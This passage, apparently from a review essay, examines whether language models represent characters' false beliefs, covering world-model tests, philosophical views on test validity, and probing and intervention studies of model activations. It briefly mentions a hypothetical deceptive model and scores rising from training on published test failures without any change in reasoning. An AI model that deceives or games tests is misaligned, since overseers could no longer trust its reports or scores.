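| Model trained on text in which it moved around the ring | 57.7% |
| Ideal observer who knows the whole procedure | 76.2% |

The small model learned a hidden variable without labels. Most of its success came from recognising the current direction in the recent words, since the model trained without the ring did nearly as well. Information about which changes were possible helped a little more. The result shows that the hidden variable can be read from the model's internal states, but not that the model uses it.

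### Correct directions from an incoherent map

Good predictions can also come from a poor picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, based on taxi rides. The training data included each trip's start, destination and directions, but no map. Nearly 100% of the models' top predictions were legal turns, and a probe identified the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

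The researchers then ran two stricter tests. The first, compression, checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should if its map is accurate. The second, distinction, checks whether the model can identify continuations that are possible after one route but not the other when the routes have reached different intersections.

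| Routes used for training | Next turn legal | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| True map, for comparison | 100% | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trained models' figures of 100% are rounded. The poor scores had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal ones to simulate detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99%.

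That model's training data contained no detours, so even a perfect predictor of the data would give many legal turns a probability close to zero. The model trained on random routes is a fairer test. It handled detours much better but still failed on compression half the time. When the researchers drew the map that its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions or had to pass over others. Occasional mistakes don't explain the result, because adding random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

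A version of Connect 4 shows why legal moves are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random uses no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model must have recovered the rules completely if it identifies exactly the legal next moves in every position. But a model that is nearly right about the next move can still be far from recovering the rules.

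The same problem appeared in language models given clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues were complete. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues in the two cases, scoring only 0.21 on compression.

Researchers could apply both tests to beliefs. Whether John learns about the move by watching it, getting a phone call or finding a note, the model should make the same predictions about where he will look. If he doesn't learn about it, the predictions should differ in more than one place, including whether he is surprised when he opens the basket. A single query sentence checks only one of these differences. Ullman's altered stories tested GPT-3.5 on departures from a familiar pattern.

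Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model relies on when it learns something new. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravity generated the orbits, so a model that had discovered the law should have learned the forces on the planets from a few examples. Instead, the forces the transformer predicted implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems.

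They also trained models on the board game Othello and then taught them to predict the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. When these models learned other tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves.

This need not conflict with the finding by Shai and colleagues that transformers keep apart states with the same next prediction, because the two teams measured different things. Shai and colleagues tested what a regression could recover from the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what the models relied on when they learned a new task. A model may contain a distinction but make little use of it. The systems also differed greatly in size, since Othello has far more than 36 positions. Even if a probe could detect John's belief in a story, the model might not rely on that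 information.

### Three views of a model that passes

Trott and colleagues set out three ways to interpret a model's success on a false-belief test, and do not endorse any of them.

| View | What success shows about the model | What it shows about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is enough (the "duck test") | It can attribute beliefs, at least to some degree | It works for models as well as people |
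| No behaviour could be enough ("axiomatic rejection") | Nothing about attributing beliefs | It is flawed |
| The test is valid for people but not for models ("differential construct validity") | It may have passed in some other way | It can still work for people |

One argument for relying on behaviour is that psychologists have used it as evidence that infants and apes represent beliefs, so refusing to accept the same kind of evidence from a model looks like a double standard. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) makes another argument, that a system that predicts very well must have some sort of understanding. Its example is a geometry proof that breaks off just before the name of a point. Someone who merely recognises the text as a proof can guess that the next symbol will name a point, but someone who understands the geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain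 which point. By the same reasoning, a model that predicted every kind of story well would need something that functions like belief tracking.

The taxi results show that "very well" has to include unusual cases. Supporters of the behavioural view can accept that and ask for more varied tests. Trott and colleagues take this approach from Halina's work on a similar dispute about animals, in which sceptics argue that a chimpanzee may respond to visible cues without thinking about anyone's mind. Halina's answer is to test many cues that look different but each prevent someone from seeing, such as closed eyes, a screen and a turned head. If an animal treats them all alike, the simplest explanation is that it groups them by how they affect what someone else can see. Supporters of the behavioural view would accept the same pattern across many kinds of story as evidence that a model attributes beliefs,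 provided they would accept it from people.

People who reject all such evidence point to what a language model lacks, such as a body, goals, a social life and contact with the things its words refer to. They can argue that understanding John's mistake involves knowing what it is to look for something and find it gone, and that a model trained on text has learned only how people describe such events. On this view, GPT-3's success shows that a system can pass the test without the ability the test was meant to measure, much as absurd results have exposed flaws in brain imaging methods. No output would change this conclusion, but evidence that a system had the missing features could, for instance evidence that it had learned by acting in a physical and social world.

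The weakest of the common arguments for this position is that a model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to track the truth as a by-product. Their reply concerns a model's own beliefs, but it applies equally to keeping track of John's beliefs. It doesn't answer the arguments about bodies and social life, though supporters of those arguments still need to explain why following a character's belief in a written story requires either.

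The third view, which Ullman put forward in reply to Kosinski, allows the test to keep its value for children. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, psychologists take this as a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but that would be no reason to think children pass the same way.

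Some language models do very well on false-belief stories but badly on the matching true-belief ones, which a person who understood both stories would be unlikely to do. Supporters of the third view would want evidence about the process behind the answers. Finding that people and models use different processes would support that view, while finding a close match would count against it.

It is hard to say how close the match has to be. Trott and colleagues, following the philosopher Ned Block, point out that a loose standard would count some systems as having minds when they don't, while a strict one would exclude minds that merely work differently from ours. Even if models and people did use similar processes, researchers would still have to decide whether to call those processes belief attribution, since they might be simpler and general-purpose.

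### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking two different questions. The positive and negative results can both be correct, because most positive results show that models give the same answers as people, while most negative results come from altered stories that test whether models reach those answers in the same way.

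Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about a model's computation, partly because no list of tests could cover everything people do with their understanding of minds. Also, if developers train a commercial model on published test failures, its score can rise without any change in how it reaches its answers. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend openly available models, which stay the same after a test is published.

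The evidence they want comes from tests that change the situation but keep the principle the same. For example, a model might learn from scenes in which someone crosses a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on whether it expects a person to go through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. Both scenes depend on the principle that people avoid unnecessary effort.

Muchovej and colleagues designed a test that also checks for an underlying model of minds without assuming that it resembles ours. If a system has such a model, it should be able to use it in both directions, predicting actions from beliefs and inferring beliefs from actions. Suppose it predicts that John will go to the box 90% of the time if he believes it holds apples, and 30% of the time if he believes it holds oranges. If both beliefs were equally likely beforehand and John then goes to the box, the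 probability that he believes it holds apples should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

The researchers collected GPT-4o's next-token probabilities for actions across many combinations of beliefs, desires and facts. They used these probabilities to calculate what the model should infer from each action, then compared that with what it did infer. The calculated and actual inferences did not correlate positively in the story about fruit. In the story about films, their correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

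GPT-4o did better on a more lenient check, in which the researchers fed the beliefs and desires it had inferred back into its own predictions and tested whether they led to the original action. In the story about films, they did more than 80% of the time. This check is easy to pass, since there are only two possible actions and many beliefs could lead to either. The strict check may be too harsh, because post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, which can distort the correlations. The results are evidence against a precise, consistent model of minds in GPT-4o, but they do not rule out a rougher one.

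### Whether a probability is a degree of confidence

If a model gives "basket" a probability of 98%, that is its estimate of how likely the word is to come next. This is different from how sure the model is about what John believes, and from how sure John is.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the step from a word's probability to a model's confidence, which philosophers call a credence. Even when the model answers a direct question, they find no satisfactory rule for taking that step. Suppose someone asks whether John thinks the cat is in the basket, and a model gives these invented probabilities for its reply:

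| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Other ways of saying yes, such as "Sure" | 0.10 |
| No, in any wording | 0.20 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

Three possible rules give three different credences:

- The probability of "Yes" gives 50%. But "Sure" means the same thing, and there is no reason to leave it out.
- Adding the other ways of saying yes gives 60%. Some of the remaining probability is on irrelevant words, however, so the credences for yes and no don't add up to 100%.
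- Dividing by the total for yes and no gives 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. This leaves out "Probably", which does express an attitude to the question.

It isn't obvious how to include "Probably", because the word expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability. Rewording the question can also change all the probabilities, even if the meaning stays the same. A query sentence is even less direct, since "basket" isn't a reply about John's belief.

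Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. To be persuaded, they would need to see that credences explain a model's abilities better than learned patterns of words do, and they would need a reason to expect a given measurement to reflect those credences. Probes that detect whether a sentence is true from a model's activations provide some support, but the information they pick up need not work like a belief or come in degrees.

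This is a problem for anyone who reads exact probabilities as the model's confidence about a character. It is less of a problem for testing whether the model is sensitive to John's absence, because a researcher can show that his absence reliably raises the probability of "basket" without deciding what the model is confident about.

### Four standards for a representation of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that researchers should look inside models, because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on them. An economist can find out what people think by offering them bets, but winning a bet doesn't benefit a model. But researchers can read and alter a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain activity.

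One proposal sets four standards that an internal representation should meet before researchers call it a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The proposal is about what the model itself takes to be true, but with some changes, the same standards can apply to a representation of what a character believes.

| Standard | For the model's own beliefs | For John's belief in the cat story |
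|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about well-established facts | It matches what John believes, even when he is wrong |
| Coherence | It stays consistent when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with another | If he believes the cat is in the basket, he doesn't also believe it is elsewhere |
| Uniformity | The same method can read it across different subjects | The method also works for David's wine and Sam's popcorn |
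| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it changes where the model predicts John will look |

Meeting one standard isn't enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that had distinguished true from false statements about common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added sentences with negations, such as one denying that Paris is the capital of France, its accuracy dropped to 40–60%. The probe had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

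Researchers who test a probe on real facts can only use statements whose truth is well established. Those statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to look up, so the probe could be detecting any of these properties. In a story, the writer decides what is true and what each character believes, and can vary them separately. If a probe still gives "basket" for John and "box" for Mark when the facts and the wording change, it is much more likely to be detecting their beliefs.

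A model's mistakes provide another check. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Harding's criterion that a pattern of activations represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. When a model wrongly predicts that John will look in the box, a representation of his belief should sometimes be wrong in the same way. If a probe read the correct belief every time while the model kept giving the wrong answer, it would have found information that the model wasn't using.

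The standard of use is hard to test for a model's own beliefs because their effect depends on the model's goals. Accurate beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one. The prediction is more specific for a character's belief. If a researcher changes the model's record of John's belief from "basket" to "box", the model should become more likely to predict that he looks in the box, but its answers about Mark's belief and the cat's actual location should stay the same. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) looks for mechanisms of this kind in models' activations.

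## Experiments on the model's internal activations

If a model tracks where John thinks the cat is, that information should be somewhere in its activations. Researchers try to read it with probes and change it with interventions.

### How probes and interventions work

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many stories and records its activations at a chosen point, such as the last token. Each recording gets a label, for instance 1 if John believes the cat is in the basket and 0 if he believes it is in the box. Most probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

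P(label is 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · x + b))]

Here *x* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are the weights and the constant that best fit the training stories. If the two activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −1, then the total is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. The researcher then tests the probe on stories it was not trained on.

A successful probe may have detected something that only correlates with its label, as with Herrmann and Levinstein's probe for truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its probes for true statements may instead detect how likely or coherent a statement is. That would be a particular problem here, because a probe that detects likelihood would largely duplicate the information in the next-word probabilities.

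A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself, since the activations carry much of the information in the text. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with probes on an untrained network.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Shai and colleagues' transformers, for example, kept distinctions that made no difference to their next prediction. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations that seem to record John's belief. If the prediction stays the same, those activations probably aren't producing it. If the prediction changes, comparing the result with that of a random change of the same size helps to rule out the possibility that the intervention simply disrupted the model.

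### Story facts in a row of beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, applied both methods to facts instead of beliefs, using two older models, BART and T5. In one set of texts, each text first describes the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix them. After each run of instructions, they tested whether a probe could identify what each beaker now contained from the activations at the words that first described it.

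| Basis for the prediction | Beakers correct |
|---|---|
| T5's activations | 75.5% |
| An untrained network's activations | 64.9% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% |
| Always naming the most common final contents | 32.4% |

Training the language model raises the probe's accuracy by about 11 percentage points over the untrained network. The probe got every beaker right at once only 14.3% of the time, but a baseline that assumes nothing has changed never did.

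For the intervention, the researchers took two texts with the same opening description. The first beaker was emptied at the end of one text, and the second beaker at the end of the other. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first, so that the combined activations should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text described. T5 then wrote an instruction consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts.

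This is good evidence that these models used an updated record of the facts. It supports reading a curve for a fact query as a sign that a model follows the story, but it doesn't concern anyone's beliefs. BART and T5 also process text differently from the GPT-style models used for the probability curves. In BART and T5, the activations at the words of the opening description can depend on later instructions, whereas in GPT-style models the activations at a word depend only on the text up to that word. A GPT-style model's updated record would therefore have to be in the activations at later words.

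Li and colleagues also leave open whether a model's wrong predictions come from errors in its record of the facts.

### What a character knows and what the reader knows

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for two points of view in the same activations. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They added a statement about what the pitcher contains and labelled it true or false twice, once from Noor's point of view and once from that of a reader who knows everything.

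| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True for the reader | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

They trained a probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 7 billion parameters. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each kind of probe, averaged over 100 random splits of the stories into training and test sets.

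| What the probe reads | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Overall | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true for the reader | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 50% |
| Whether it is true for the character | 80.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% | 50% |
| Both at once | 84.0% | 75.3% | 79.0% | 25% |

Probes could detect the reader's point of view from many attention heads, but from most heads they did no better than guessing on the character's. The probes that did best on the character's point of view were detecting more than the story facts, because a probe that detected only those would get every statement wrong when the character missed the change.

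However, 50% is too low a standard for the second row. Suppose a head separately encodes whether the statement fits the facts and whether Noor saw the swap, but the model has never combined the two into a belief. A weighted sum of the two can still get three of the four cases right, an accuracy of 75%, for instance by labeling the statement "true for Noor" only when she saw the swap and the statement fits the facts. Zhu and colleagues tested their best heads against 75%, and the best one beat it by only about three percentage points.

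The probe that reads both labels is weaker evidence than its score suggests, for a similar reason. Its four possible answers correspond to the four rows of Noor's table, and the same two separate pieces of information are enough to identify the row. The probes therefore show clearly that the model has the information needed to work out Noor's belief, but are weaker evidence that it has combined that information.

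The researchers then pushed the activations of selected heads in various directions while the models answered questions about what a character believes. They also tested DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Direction of the push | Mistral: character sees | Mistral: character misses | DeepSeek: character sees | DeepSeek: character misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 73 | 47 |
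| Random | 97 | 33 | 72 | 49 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 73 | 50 |
| Away from "true for the reader" | 84 | 49 | 65 | 46 |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85 | 66 | 63 | 74 |

Pushing the activations towards "true for the character" had almost no effect, although the probe for that label had been fairly accurate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal for the reader's point of view overpowered the signal for the character's. Alternatively, the models may make little use of that direction.

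The last push had a large effect, raising accuracy on false-belief stories and lowering it on true-belief ones. Part of the effect was therefore a general push towards the outdated belief, like that of the "think" vector. But the push also made Mistral more sensitive to whether the character saw the change. If we count every wrong answer as the opposite belief, Mistral before the push chose the outdated belief 28 percentage points more often when the character missed the change than when the character saw it. After the push, the difference was 51 points. The share of stories that DeepSeek got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%.

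Some of Mistral's original errors had little to do with beliefs. In one story, a cat crushes Juan's tomatoes and he doesn't notice. Mistral chose the letter for "crushed and unsuitable" but wrote next to it that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect. After the push, the letter and the words matched. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from Mistral getting better at matching answers to letters.

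The same push also helped on a different style of story, in which someone moves an object. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions about these stories rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, compared with 63.3% under a random push. Its score on general exam questions stayed about the same, so the push did not just make the model better or worse overall.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a follow-up with more model families and sizes. Probes for characters' beliefs worked better in larger and instruction-tuned models, but they were sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. Probes for the reader's point of view were more stable. The study by Zhu and colleagues therefore gives moderate support to the idea that what a character saw affects a model's output through its activations, at least in two small post-trained models and in stories that explicitly state whether the character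 noticed the change.

### How a model finds the answer by looking back

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced step by step how a model gets from a simple story to an answer about it, which a probe doesn't show. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other did. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains.

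In Llama 3 70B Instruct, the process appears to work as follows:

1. The model labels things by their order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second.
2. At the word "coffee", the activations combine three labels: second character, second object and second drink. The labels at "beer" are all "first".
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, their labels reach the last token. Attention matches them with the labels at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink".
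4. Attention then uses that label to find the drink again, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers call each of the last two steps a lookback. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, no drink has both the labels "first character" and "second object", so the right answer is "unknown". The prompt tells the model to give this answer when a character has no belief about a container.

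The best evidence comes from an intervention on the model's activations. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla fills the cup with tea first, and Bob then fills the bottle with another drink. The question is the same, but the answer is now "tea", the first drink. They then ran the model on the original story and replaced its activations at the last token with those from the second story, one layer at a time.

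| Layer copied | Answer to the original story | What the activations seem to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Between 34 and 52 | beer | the label "first drink" |
| After 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer for the original story and doesn't appear in the second one. If the middle layers had carried the answer as a word, copying them would have produced "tea". The lookback explanation predicts "beer" because the label "first drink" refers to the beer in the original story. When the researchers repeated the test on 80 pairs of stories, copying the later layers changed the answer as predicted in every pair, and copying the middle layers did so consistently.

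Another intervention replaced the activations at the two drinks with those from a story whose two sentences were in the opposite order. This swapped the labels but kept the words and the question the same. Around layers 33 to 38, the swap made the model name the other drink.

These tests count how often the model's answer matches the predicted word. The mechanism therefore predicts which answer the model gives, but not whether that answer has a probability of 60% or 99%. It supports reading a large change in a probability curve as a change in what the model retrieves, but it doesn't help interpret the curve's exact height.

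### When one character can see another

Some versions of the story add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob should then believe that the cup contains coffee. The researchers found that the model forms another label at the sentence about who can see whom, and uses it when it processes the question. They located the label by replacing activations with those from a version of the story in which the character can see the other's actions.

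| Activations replaced | Layers at which the answer changes from "unknown" to the drink |
|---|---|
| At the sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| At the question and answer | after 31 |
| At both | all layers after 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing either place alone isn't enough. Prakash and colleagues explain this as another lookback, in which the sentence holds one copy of the label, the question holds another, and the two have to match before the model can retrieve anything. They are less sure what the model retrieves, but the results when they blocked attention to earlier sentences suggested that it was the order label of the character being watched.

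When the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model seems to store a label for that relation, but it doesn't need to update a list of everything Bob believes. It can work out the answer when it reads the query. Tang and colleagues found something similar for the locations of objects. Each point on a sentence-by-sentence curve may therefore show what a model can work out when it reads the query sentence, rather than a belief it had already recorded.

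### How far the lookback results extend

The researchers looked for models that could do the task reliably, and all three they analysed were post-trained. The table includes two others for comparison.

| Model | Characters unaware of each other | Story says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B (base) | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct (analysed) | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (analysed) | 95.2% | 92.3% |
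| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct (analysed) | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 52.2% | 36.0% |

The three analysed models gave similar results, which is good evidence that the mechanism isn't peculiar to one network. But all the tests used stories each model had already answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes. OLMo 2, whose log-odds best predicted people's answers in the replication by Trott and colleagues, did poorly on these stories, so we can't assume that its probabilities come from the same process.

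The stories also leave out the central difficulty of the false-belief test. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no idea, and nobody moves or replaces anything. In the cat story, by contrast, John has an outdated belief, so the model has to choose between two locations for the same cat.

Prakash and colleagues ran some of their interventions on the stories used by Zhu and colleagues, which do include false beliefs. The results were similar and appeared at similar layers, but the labels occupied different directions in the activations. The labels therefore fall short of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity, because a method that reads a label in one set of stories might fail in the other. None of the three analysed models could reliably handle three-character stories about who can see whom, so the researchers tested the three-character mechanism only in Qwen, and only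 in stories where the characters are unaware of each other.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that models use other methods besides order labels to retrieve such information. A model might find the drink through the word "Carla", without using her place in the order, or it might use a pointer that identifies the answer word directly. The beer experiment shows that order labels can determine the answer, but it isn't suited to detecting such a pointer working alongside them, because a pointer to "tea" would fail in a story with no tea.

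### Outdated beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin and colleagues studied stories in which a character's information does go out of date, using one of the same models, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching task without beliefs, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it, and the question is where the photograph shows it. A third task uses Python, where `b = a.copy()` saves the current values of the list `a`, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so later changes to `a` also appear in `b`.

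The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time and measured the change in the difference between the two answers' scores. That difference is the same as their log-odds, because the total in the softmax formula cancels out:

log [P(old) / P(new)] = s(old) − s(new)

They found two largely separate groups of heads. One, mostly in layers 29 to 35, signals whether the information in question is out of date, and the other, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. Adding the effects of changing only the answer to the effects of changing only whether it was out of date predicted the effects of changing both, with a correlation of 0.98. A second model, Gemma 2 27B, showed a similar pattern.

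Mostly the same heads signalled outdated information in all three tasks. To check whether the signal was also the same across tasks, the researchers took the average difference between outdated and current cases in each task and added it to the heads while the model processed belief stories.

| Task that supplied the signal | Shift in log-odds on belief stories |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20.9 |
| Photographs | 23.2 |
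| Python code | 15.6 |

Reversing the signal reversed the effect. The shifts are measured relative to random changes of the same size, and a shift of 20.9 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about a billion. A plot of probabilities would show little of this change, because a word already at 99.99% can barely rise.

The transfer was weaker in other directions. On the code task, signals from the belief and photograph tasks had less than 40% of the effect of the code task's own signal.

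This study gives the most direct support for reading a shift in log-odds as a response to a character's outdated information. It also changes the interpretation of that response, because the signal the researchers found seems to indicate that information is out of date, whether the information is in Alice's mind, a photograph or a program. They did not find a signal specific to beliefs, though they can't rule one out. In people, by contrast, one region of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and the usual interpretation is that it specialises in reasoning about minds.

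The belief stories all come from three templates, in which the outdated answer is always mentioned first. Trott and colleagues found that this order alone raised GPT-3's log-odds for the first location. Sahin and colleagues separated the effect of being outdated from the effect of position only in the code task, where the signal followed whether the information was out of date much more closely than it followed the answer's position.

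They also did not test more complicated stories, or a character who learns several new things in turn, as John does in the 2023 version of the cat curve. They cite an earlier search for especially difficult sequences of events, on which GPT-4o got 9% of the answers right and Llama 3.1 70B got none. Heads that explain success on a simple story may be of little help on these harder ones.

### Damaging a few parameters

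Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed models' parameters instead of their activations. They searched for the parameters that matter most to the last word of a belief story, using the average squared effect of a tiny change in each one on the model's error:

importance of parameter i = average of (∂error / ∂θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the value of the parameter. They left out parameters that also mattered for ordinary web text, then set the remaining ones to the average value of the other parameters in the same part of the network. Changing as few as 0.001% of the parameters, about 80,000 out of 8 billion, could substantially lower scores on Kosinski's tasks, while random changes had no such effect.

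The detailed scores are less tidy. This table shows some of the results for two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Story | Base | Base, damaged | Instruct | Instruct, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, mislabelled container | 66% | 32% | 87.5% | 96% |
| Character looks inside the container | 42% | 50% | 41% | 17% |
| False belief, moved object | 48% | 20% | 68% | 64% |
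| Character hears about the move | 73% | 50.5% | 47% | 23% |
| Average of all eight kinds of story | 61.7% | 49.0% | 60.8% | 51.7% |

In the base model, the damage lowered both false-belief scores. In the instruction-tuned model, it raised one of them and lowered mainly the control scores, as if the model had become more likely to treat a character as mistaken. These parameters therefore can't simply store a model's ability to represent false beliefs. Wu and colleagues tried 25 amounts of damage for each model and reported the most harmful one, which makes the effect look larger than if they had chosen one amount in advance.

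The damage also made most of the models worse at copying text and answering exam questions. The researchers trace this to the way models encode the positions of words, which helps attention find the right part of a text. Jamba, a model that doesn't encode positions this way, did slightly better on the belief tasks after the damage.

In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says the patterns help models form internal "beliefs". The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A model needs to locate words in a story both to answer questions about beliefs and to follow a shortcut, such as naming the place where John last put the cat. The study therefore does little to show whether a probability curve reflects belief tracking or a shortcut.

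### Comparing activations and outputs in the same model

Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on false-belief stories. The best probe of its activations for the character's point of view was right 76.2% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 33% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different formats, and the probe may have relied on separate pieces of information that the model had not combined. But it suggests that a model can have much of the information it needs and still give the wrong answer, so a low probability for the right word is weak evidence that the information is missing.

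Zhu and colleagues also plotted the next-token probabilities of the two answers in one false-belief example while gradually strengthening the intervention on the activations. The probabilities shifted until the model's choice reversed. This links activations to output probabilities in a single model, but the plot doesn't show how the probabilities change as the model reads more of the story.

None of these studies measures a character's belief from the activations after each sentence and compares it with a probability curve from the same model. Li and colleagues come closest, but they probe the activations for facts about beakers, and they do so after each run of instructions. The studies of belief use complete stories.

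A researcher could fill this gap by reading the model's activations at two points after each sentence of the cat story, first at the end of the story so far and then at the end of the query sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the". If the first reading followed John's belief, the model would seem to update a record of it while reading the story. If only the second did, the model would seem to work out the belief when it reaches the query, as the lookback results suggest. The researcher could then swap the activations at each point between a version in which John watches the move and one in which he is away, to test whether they help produce the curve.
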